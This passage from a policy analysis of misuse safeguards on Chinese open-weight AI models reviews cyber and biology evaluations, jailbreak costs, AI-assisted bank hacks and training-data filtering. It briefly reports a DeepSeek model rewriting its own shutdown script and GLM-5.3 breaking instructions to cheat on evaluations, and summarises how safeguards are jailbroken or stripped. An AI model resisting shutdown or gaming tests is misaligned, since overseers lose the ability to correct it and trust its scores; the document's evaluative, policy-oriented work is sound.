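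CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing an exploit for a known software flaw, and the model refused none of them. This result matters more than the result for the 30 requests, because a working exploit helps an attacker much more than the answer to a single question. But security staff also write exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused every such task would be less useful to defenders.

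GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether each model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. A confident wrong answer would therefore have counted against GLM-5.2 even if it would have misled an attacker.

CAISI tested the American models through online services with their misuse filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without a filter. The comparison is therefore between American refusal training plus filters and Chinese refusal training alone. That is the right comparison for the group in Europe, which downloads its model. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test and which might have filters that the downloaded model lacks.

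Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test measured the model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse by a person, but it shows that a Chinese company's service can be considerably safer than its model's weights used without filters.

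In another respect, CAISI's test made GLM-5.2 look safer than it is, because it left in place refusal training that an attacker with a downloaded copy could remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.2's successor would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Attackers with that much money and some skill are limited mainly by what the model can do.

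### Kimi K3 against a simulated company

Later in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that prompted Just Security's plan. (Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro.) Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs website code inside the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of the software and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, earning partial credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but for none of the flaws did it reach the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. The leading models reached that stage for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's score therefore makes it look closer to a finished attack than it was.

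The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. In earlier tests, the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times out of ten.

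Most real companies would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which nobody was defending. Setting off an alarm carried no penalty, the designers had deliberately included a way through, and the model started with access to the network. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

However, a criminal gang does not need a high success rate. If it ran Kimi K3 against 200 networks as weak as the simulated one, it could expect to take over about 20. The model's safeguards would not prevent this, since they did not stop it from attempting the exploits or the network attack.

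### GLM-5.3 and the best American models

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported. That is close to the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

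| Model | Appeared | Score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (American, closed) | April 2026 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (American, closed) | April 2026 | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | June 2026 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | July 2026 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight) | August 2026 | 54% |

Government testers measured all of these scores except GLM-5.3's. They switched off the American models' filters to find out the most those models could do. GLM-5.2 scored 24% when they retested it alongside Kimi K3, so a difference of a few points means little.

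Outside tests broadly support Z.ai's claim. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security company Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks. However, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions to get the right answers. Cheating can inflate a score, so testers need to check how a model reached its answers as well as whether they were right.

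GLM-5.3's safeguards did not improve as much as its abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this result, but it is consistent with what CAISI found for GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues also cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

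The same abilities are useful for defence. Z.ai worked with Chinese universities and security companies to look for flaws, and says they confirmed 2,436 in 269 software projects, including parts of Android, Windows and macOS. But Z.ai held back the weights for only two weeks, which left little time to repair the flaws. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

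### How long the American lead lasts

In mid-2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, in which a model has to keep to a plan through many steps. The institute considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

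In its October 2026 article *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview after about four months. The House committees concluded that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The estimates differ partly because they compare different models on different tasks.

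If Epoch AI is right about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a hacking ability that closed models first showed in November 2026 will reach open-weight models in May or June 2027. If the lag is four months, it will reach them in March.

These dates are uncertain. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's, and GLM-5.3 then reproduced one on at least one test. Chinese developers could also lengthen the gap by withholding weights. On December 3, DeepSeek announced that each model would need separate approval for its online service and for download. The company will compare each new model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models. If it withholds a dangerous model's weights, attackers will have to use the model through its online service.

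How much misuse a model permits depends on its price as well as its ability. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack as GLM-5.2, but a gang could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### How much models help with biology

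The American lead looks smaller in scientific knowledge than in hacking. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, while the American models CAISI tested scored between 91% and 96%. On science olympiad problems, it scored 75%, compared with 79% to 83% for the American models. Even DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, where the human average was 22.6%. The virology figures come from a CNAS report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

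Even with a model that scores well on an exam, the group in Europe would still be far from having a weapon. Its members have never handled a dangerous pathogen, and a model cannot give them practical skill or a safe laboratory. Anthropic's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could give much help to a skilled scientist doing dangerous work, but the company can no longer be sure that this is true of its newest models, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, so the best Chinese models may be approaching the level at which Anthropic became uncertain.

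Anthropic also published five cases of people who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In one, a scientist outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the scientist used two of its weakest. The company estimates that these gave limited help, mostly clerical, with planning and data. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

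None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence said nobody announces such plans "in a comic book kind of way", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Google has reported one clearer case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon.

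In July 2026, graders scored nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests from terrorists, a broader test than biology alone. They judged that about a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary web search. A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its safety. Claude and an Emirati model, Falcon3, did best, and China's MiniMax was close behind. Two models whose refusal training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The graders judged only the text, so the test cannot show whether an attack would have worked. But people have already used AI as an assistant in more than 30 real plots or attacks, which together caused more than 70 deaths, though some of those attacks would presumably have happened without AI.

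### Why a state might want a biological weapon

Tests of what a model can do don't measure whether anyone wants to misuse it. In its commentary on the September summit, NTI argues that for states, perception may matter more than a model's abilities. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a government needs a strong reason to want them, and fear of a rival can be that reason.

In his commentary, Nathan Paxton notes that prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing in the gains from AI, while others describe the technology as powerful enough to end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both might see their exclusion as a threat, even if Washington tries to reassure them. They might then assume the worst about American intentions in biology too and take precautions, and each country's precautions would look like aggression to the other.

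If Paxton is right, no test of a Chinese model could detect this danger, and withholding safeguards might increase it slightly by making Beijing more suspicious. But Paxton's argument is about governments, and the case for sharing rests mainly on the threat from private attackers.

### The attacks on Korean banks

The clearest case of harm involving Chinese open-weight models began in South Korea in late September 2026. Hackers broke into several large banks, including Hana, KB Kookmin and Shinhan, and authorities suspected them of using AI agents. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) described the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills".

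Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that by October 14 the attacks had affected 16 financial companies and exposed about 100,000 personal records, including names, contact details and national identity numbers. Regulators found weak security at 130 of the 555 companies they reviewed, so better defences might have prevented some of the damage, whichever model the attacker used.

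Customers may also have moved their money. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reported that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days. Such deposits also fluctuate for other reasons, and money moved to another bank is not lost. But a larger and faster withdrawal could endanger a bank that had lost nothing directly to hackers.

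The American security company CrowdStrike investigated an attacker who wanted money and probably spoke Chinese. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates break-ins for security testing, with the AI models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Grok is made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents.

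The House committees present the Korean attacks as an early warning about Chinese models, and in their foreword mention only the Chinese tool and the DeepSeek model. Judging by CrowdStrike's list, however, the attacker seems to have used whatever worked from either country. It is hard to say how much less damage the attacker would have done without GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek.

The victims were in South Korea, so in the formula this harm belongs under third parties (T) rather than Americans (H). But American banks face the same kind of attack, and attackers can reach them over the internet too.

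### Misuse of American models

Attackers have also used American models, and their use of Anthropic's is the best documented. In November 2025 the company reported the suspected Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, in which Claude carried out much of the operation. Anthropic found that by September 2026 criminals and lone individuals were working the same way. One operation, which the company links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In North Africa it stole more than 300,000 national identity records, three times the number that the Korean attacks exposed.

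Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data for extortion. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another member of the group broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did almost all the work.

Other users wanted help with conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, and later loaded it with 12 sites in Taiwan. A state can misuse its rival's models as well as its own, so weak American safeguards can harm Americans and their allies.

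These cases partly reflect which models can be monitored, which may make Claude look more dangerous than GLM-5.3. Anthropic can see what its customers do and chooses to publish some of it, but nobody can watch a model on a private computer. Investigators usually learn which open-weight model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves traces, as in South Korea. The published record therefore probably understates the misuse of open-weight models.

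The cases also suggest that strong safeguards work, at least up to a point. Anthropic found misuse of Fable or Mythos in only one of them, where a user was copying a model's abilities. The others all involved its less guarded models. But some people turned to other companies' models. One service that gave virologists covert access to Claude sent the requests Claude refused to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days.

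Some American models are also permissive. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran the same automated attacks on four of them to measure the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given field, such as chemical or cyber attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every field, and $24 for cyber alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The group found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

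The weakest and strongest American models therefore differed more than two-hundredfold. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If some American companies have not adopted these defences, Washington can't assume that Chinese companies lack only the knowledge to do so. Washington could also reduce the harm to Americans without Beijing's agreement by making xAI and Google improve their safeguards.

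### Estimating the harm to Americans

In the worked example, misuse of Chinese models does $10 billion of harm to Americans a year. The Korean attacks suggest that data theft alone would have to grow enormously to reach that figure. If each exposed record cost $200 to deal with (an invented number), 100,000 records would cost $20 million, and the United States would need to suffer 500 such waves of attacks in a year to lose $10 billion. An attack that shut down hospitals or a payment system would cost far more per victim, and GLM-5.3 is better suited to such an attack than GLM-5.2 was.

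The biological part of the estimate could be much larger, but it is far less certain. The $1 trillion epidemic from the earlier example would account for the whole $10 billion if Chinese models raised its yearly chance by 1 percentage point, but for only $100 million if they raised it by 0.01 points. CAISI's biology test cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts answers rather than successful attacks. A better estimate would require experiments on whether beginners perform harmless laboratory tasks better with a model than with only a search engine.

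## Whether shared safeguards would reduce misuse

Sharing a safeguard prevents only a fraction (q in the formula) of the harm Americans can expect from Chinese models. That fraction could be small for two reasons. First, people can alter a model they have downloaded, so many safeguards would not last. Second, Chinese developers may already know how to guard their models but see too little reason to do it, in which case they would probably not use an American filter either.

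### What survives a download

An attacker can use a Chinese open-weight model through the developer's service, through another company that hosts it, or by running a private copy. A safeguard may work on one of these routes and fail on another.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works, unless the host alters the model | The user can remove it |
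| Misuse filter | Works | Works only if the host installs it | Absent |
| Account monitoring | Works | Works only if the host keeps records | Absent |
| Data filtering | Works | Works | Largely lasts, but the user can supply the missing material |

According to CAISI, people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Attackers don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one person can post an altered version for everyone else. Refusal training as good as Claude's would therefore do little to stop the group in Europe. It would still hinder people who use Z.ai's service and people who don't think to look for an altered copy.

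Running a private copy of the largest models is hard, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. An attacker would have to rent specialised chips or use a hosted service, which might run a filter.

The effect on q depends on how many attackers use each route. Suppose a filter stopped half of the harm passing through the developer's own service and none of the rest. For q to reach the 0.2 in the worked example, that service would have to account for 40% of the harm. If it accounted for only 10%, q would be 0.05, and at k = 2 the largest commercial gain the United States should tolerate would fall from $1.5 billion to $0.15 billion. Nobody has published the real shares, and attackers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid a service that keeps records.

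### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering is the main candidate for a safeguard that lasts, because nobody can extract from a downloaded model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training text for terms common in writing about dangerous biology and kept the documents with few or none of them. They then used a small AI model to choose which of the remaining documents to leave out. Finally, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and compared those trained on the filtered text with one trained on all of it.

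Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the biology of weapons but did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects. To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, the researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, roughly two thousand books' worth. The models still resisted this retraining, and by the researchers' measure they were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. A government could gather far more text and continue the training. A small group would find this harder, though some of its members might manage it.

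The researchers also confirmed the method's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. If the group in Europe had the right scientific papers, its model could help interpret them. But the group would have to know which papers to look for, and part of the uplift from an unfiltered model is that it can identify them.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. A larger model that is good at science might work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology, which no developer would remove.

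Data is filtered before training, so sharing an American data filter could not change models already on download sites. It might not help the next version either, because developers often build several versions on one base. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. A shared filter would help only when a Chinese company next trained a model from scratch.

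Some Chinese companies have started limiting training data without American help. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in the training data for its Hy4 model to reduce the risk of misuse. Moonshot did something similar for K3.1 Pro and also published numbers on how well it worked.

### What filtering achieved in Kimi K3.1 Pro

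Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. According to the launch post, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general data it used midway through training and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

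Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

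| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores exactly match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21, though a set of 42 or 63 tasks could also produce them. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of the filtering is only two tasks, which could easily be due to luck.

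Even if the drop is real, it matters little. Further training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and the filtering reversed about a sixth of that gain, so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is far better at hacking than K3.

An attacker could also make up the difference by trying again, which is cheap. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 54% for the other version. Its success rate would rise to 89% with four attempts and 94% with five. The real gains would probably be somewhat smaller, because tasks differ and the model may fail at the hardest ones however often it tries.

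Because attackers can switch models, the relevant comparison for q is with the best alternative. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the best open-weight model in the table would have scored 90.5%. The best is instead DeepSeek's, at 85.7%, so the filtering lowered the top score among models attackers could download by about 5 points.

This is weak evidence against data filtering in biology. A person who knows how a program manages its memory already knows much of what is needed to break it, so a model that is good at coding will be fairly good at hacking no matter what its developer removes from the training data. Growing a dangerous virus depends more on particular facts that a model can lack. Moonshot also removed the material only after Kimi K3's original training, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about security.

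According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want its open weights to advance what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That delay gives defenders some time. But the closed models came with filters and monitored accounts, so an open model that nearly matches them may be the first that attackers can use freely. The level of hacking capability Moonshot is willing to release will also rise whenever the closed models improve.

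American companies may not be able to teach Moonshot to do better. They have mostly left hacking skills in their models and relied on filters and customer checks to keep criminals from using those skills, but anyone who downloads a model can avoid these safeguards.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer can make system-level safeguards last longer by delaying the release of a model's weights. Between October 23 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, people could use the model only through Moonshot or a company with Moonshot's permission, so a good misuse filter could have covered every user. That period was due to last 12 days at most, and Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks.

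Delays that short are useful mainly for testing. If outsiders found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the developer could still decide to withhold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends making this the normal procedure, with several levels of access between open and closed. Developers would open a model further only when they had credible evidence that they could reduce the risks. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards work before releasing the weights, since it could not repair them afterwards.

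The surest way to keep a filter in place is to withhold the model's weights permanently. Alibaba has done this with its most powerful model, and DeepSeek's new policy of approving downloads separately could have the same effect. An American filter would be much more useful to these companies than to one that releases all its weights. However, someone could still steal the withheld weights, and users lose the privacy and freedom that made Chinese models popular.

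The United States could reasonably make any offer of a filter conditional on developers using it only for models whose weights they keep private. The filter would do little good on models about to be posted for download. The condition would also reduce the risk that a borrowed filter encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### What Chinese developers could already build

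Sharing will also achieve little if Chinese developers can make good safeguards themselves but choose not to. The general methods behind misuse filters, data filtering and refusal training are public. Moonshot's comparison shows that at least one Chinese developer can trace a dangerous ability to its source in the training data and measure the effect of removing that source.

Chinese researchers can test for dangerous abilities too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 Chinese, American and European models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework it wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may release green models normally, must strengthen the safeguards on yellow ones, and must either suspend work on red ones or keep them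 from the public.

For biology, the laboratory tested whether models could find and correct mistakes in lab procedures, the kind of practical help a beginner would need. It also tested their knowledge of dangerous organisms and how often they refused to share it. None of the models reached the red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It finished testing in July 2025, so the results don't cover GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro.

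Shanghai AI Lab ran some of its tests with Inspect, a program that UK AISI wrote and made freely available. This kind of sharing has therefore already happened without any agreement between governments. It is also among the least risky kinds, because the program runs tests but contains no dangerous biological information itself.

Other Chinese institutions do similar work. CAICT, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT usually reports its results without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which to avoid and the developers suffer little embarrassment. Concordia AI is more open. Its public platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracks the risks of models from 15 developers worldwide.

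### Why developers leave models poorly guarded

GLM-5.2's uneven safeguards fit the idea that developers add protections when they have a reason to. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks, which paying security companies also need done. It was strongest against agent hijacking, which could harm its own customers. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. Z.ai evidently has engineers who can make a model resist attack.

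GLM-5.2's answers to biology questions are harder to interpret. A model should obviously refuse a request to break into a hospital's network, but a developer needs virologists to decide whether a question about how a virus enters cells is dangerous. GLM-5.2 may answer too many biology questions because Z.ai did not care to stop it or because nobody there knew which ones were dangerous. American experts could help with the second problem.

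GLM-5.3 provides better evidence that a developer lacked skill. Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening the model's controls, yet simple techniques still got past them most of the time in Anthropic's tests. Z.ai probably cared about the danger, since it announced it, but perhaps only enough to spend two weeks on it.

Cost also matters. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the hypothetical filter costing $6 million a year would have used about 6% of it, a large share for something few customers ask for. Z.ai could still afford it, since investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026.

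Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement and seldom as a research priority of their own. Several people at the conference also blamed American chip limits, which they said left less computing power for testing. They have an obvious interest in getting those limits lifted, but the complaint may be partly true. If it is, CAISI could help by doing more of the testing itself and privately telling Chinese developers which requests their models should have refused. This would save the developers computing power without giving them any chips.

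Companies' disclosures also suggest that safety has had a low priority. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch day. For 813 models, the firm found no safety disclosure.

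The 3.6% figure measures only what companies publish, and they may have tested many more models privately. It also counts a small model from 2021 the same as GLM-5.3, so a company that released one model in 20 sizes and tested only the largest and most dangerous would score 5%. The nine results available by launch are more informative, because results published later can't help anyone decide whether the release is wise.

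Promises have not been enough to change this. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, France's Mistral and America's xAI. xAI is free to hire people who have built good safeguards at other American companies, so its grade strongly suggests that know-how alone is not enough to produce them.

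### The changes of autumn 2026

Several Chinese companies became more careful within a few months without the United States sharing safeguards with them. Tencent disclosed the most. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on November 4, it promised to publish the weights and a system card, a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The card was 81 pages long, and Thorbecke reports that it included independent testers' assessments of the most serious risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. Tencent said in its press release that its approach to open models focuses on cybersecurity and biological safety.

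DeepSeek also commissioned outsiders to study whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, but that study would not show whether the model helps people make weapons. The company's December policy on downloads is more relevant to misuse. Alibaba's new guardrails and Z.ai's security reviews before the staged release of GLM-5.3 are closer to what the United States would aim for by sharing safeguards, although a review protects people only if the company acts on the findings. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

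These changes suggest that the companies' motives shifted more than their knowledge. The attacks on Korean banks began in late September, when both governments were also discussing AI safety. Moonshot announced its cuts a month later. But these events may not explain all of the changes, because some of the work probably started earlier in the year. Tencent may have chosen the training data for Hy4 before the attacks. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were already improving on its platform, which covers both American and Chinese developers.

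The trend affects q in two opposite ways. A company that has begun to take misuse seriously is more likely to run a filter it receives. It is also more likely to build its own, in which case the shared filter prevents additional harm only until the company's own is ready. If Alibaba were a year away from a good biology filter, an American one would provide a year of better protection. Sharing would make the biggest difference to a company that wants a safeguard but is struggling to build one, which may describe Z.ai better than Alibaba.

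### What Beijing asks of developers

The Chinese government could give some companies the motive they lack. In September 2026 TC260, a standards committee, issued version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Thorbecke, this version explicitly adds the risk that people lose control of AI. That month Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the dangers of combining AI with biology. The framework is not a law, but officials have announced plans for legislation that would cover AI from development to use.

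The Asia Society found that Chinese authorities remain concerned mainly with information security and the content AI generates. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a test the government began developing in July covers concerns such as data leaks and false statements presented as fact. A model could do well on such a test and still explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

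The Chinese government has also not stopped developers from publishing powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It notes that Beijing benefits from openness in ways that include goodwill abroad and worldwide use of Chinese technology. Receiving an American filter would not change Beijing's reasons for allowing open releases.

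In October, however, China proposed its first step against the spread of AI hacking tools. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the draft rules would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write or disguise malicious software, and restrict exports of AI tools that look for flaws. Concordia AI does not expect the rules to end open-weight releases, but they show that Beijing is willing to limit what foreigners can obtain from Chinese companies when it sees a danger to important computer systems. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to biology and required a working filter, American help would become more useful because developers would have to meet that requirement.

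### What China could not easily make for itself

If most safeguard methods are public, the United States has less to offer. A Chinese developer can write its own filter software and train its own model to refuse. It would have more trouble reproducing what American companies and government testers have gathered through expert judgement or by watching attackers.

One of these is a good biological test set. China has plenty of virologists, and Shanghai AI Lab has already written its own tests, so the obstacle is time and money more than ability. A full American set would still save a Chinese developer months of work. It is also the most sensitive item to hand over, and CAISI keeps its own biology questions private. It would be safer for American testers to run the set on a Chinese model and share only the scores.

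A developer with a capable model can generate thousands of obvious examples to train a filter on what to block. The valuable examples are the borderline ones, such as two similar questions about a virus, only one of which is dangerous. Anthropic needed outside experts to sort these out before it could reduce the number of biology requests that its filter diverted. A Chinese company might take a long time to reach the same accuracy, and would have to repeat some of the work in Chinese. But a collection of borderline questions labelled by experts would also show an attacker which wordings get through. Such a collection is less sensitive than a test set with answers, but still too sensitive to publish.

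Threat reports are the hardest shared safeguard to replace, because Z.ai can hire a virologist but can't see who misuses Claude. When Claude refused requests from the covert service for virologists, the service passed them to another company's model, where Anthropic had no power to stop them. A report to that company might have ended that use of its model.

Such reports reveal how a company detects misuse, and they may contain personal information about customers who turn out to be innocent. Anthropic could hardly send a Chinese company details of a hacking group that it suspects of working for the Chinese state. But a report on an ordinary criminal gang can identify the accounts to close while leaving out most of the detection method. This kind of report is the least sensitive of the three. It may also give the developer more reason to act, because a developer that learns its model is helping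 a gang to rob hospitals has a specific problem to deal with and can no longer say that it did not know.

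## Whether better safeguards help a rival sell its models

The rival's commercial gain (G) from a shared safeguard depends on whom the safeguard protects. Some safeguards protect the buyer. For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent read its email wants one that resists hijacking, gets its facts right and keeps patients' records private. Other safeguards protect outsiders, such as the people who would die if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

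A hospital has little reason to pay for misuse safeguards. Suppose a well-guarded model costs it $10,000 a year more than a poorly guarded one. Buying the cheaper model doesn't make its patients more likely to catch an engineered disease, because a terrorist can use that model whether or not the hospital does. The externality that discourages developers from spending on these safeguards therefore discourages their customers too.

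Some buyers do have reason to want safeguards against misuse. A school that puts a chatbot on its website would be embarrassed if the chatbot told a pupil how to make a bomb. A regulator could require hospitals to buy only models with good misuse safeguards, and an insurer might ask for them if courts began to hold companies liable for what their AI helped strangers do. Some buyers may also care about preventing misuse for its own sake. The evidence on how many buyers fall into these groups comes mostly from what people use, what they pay for and how they react to refusals.

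### Usage and spending

Chinese models are popular despite their weak misuse safeguards. Hall cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

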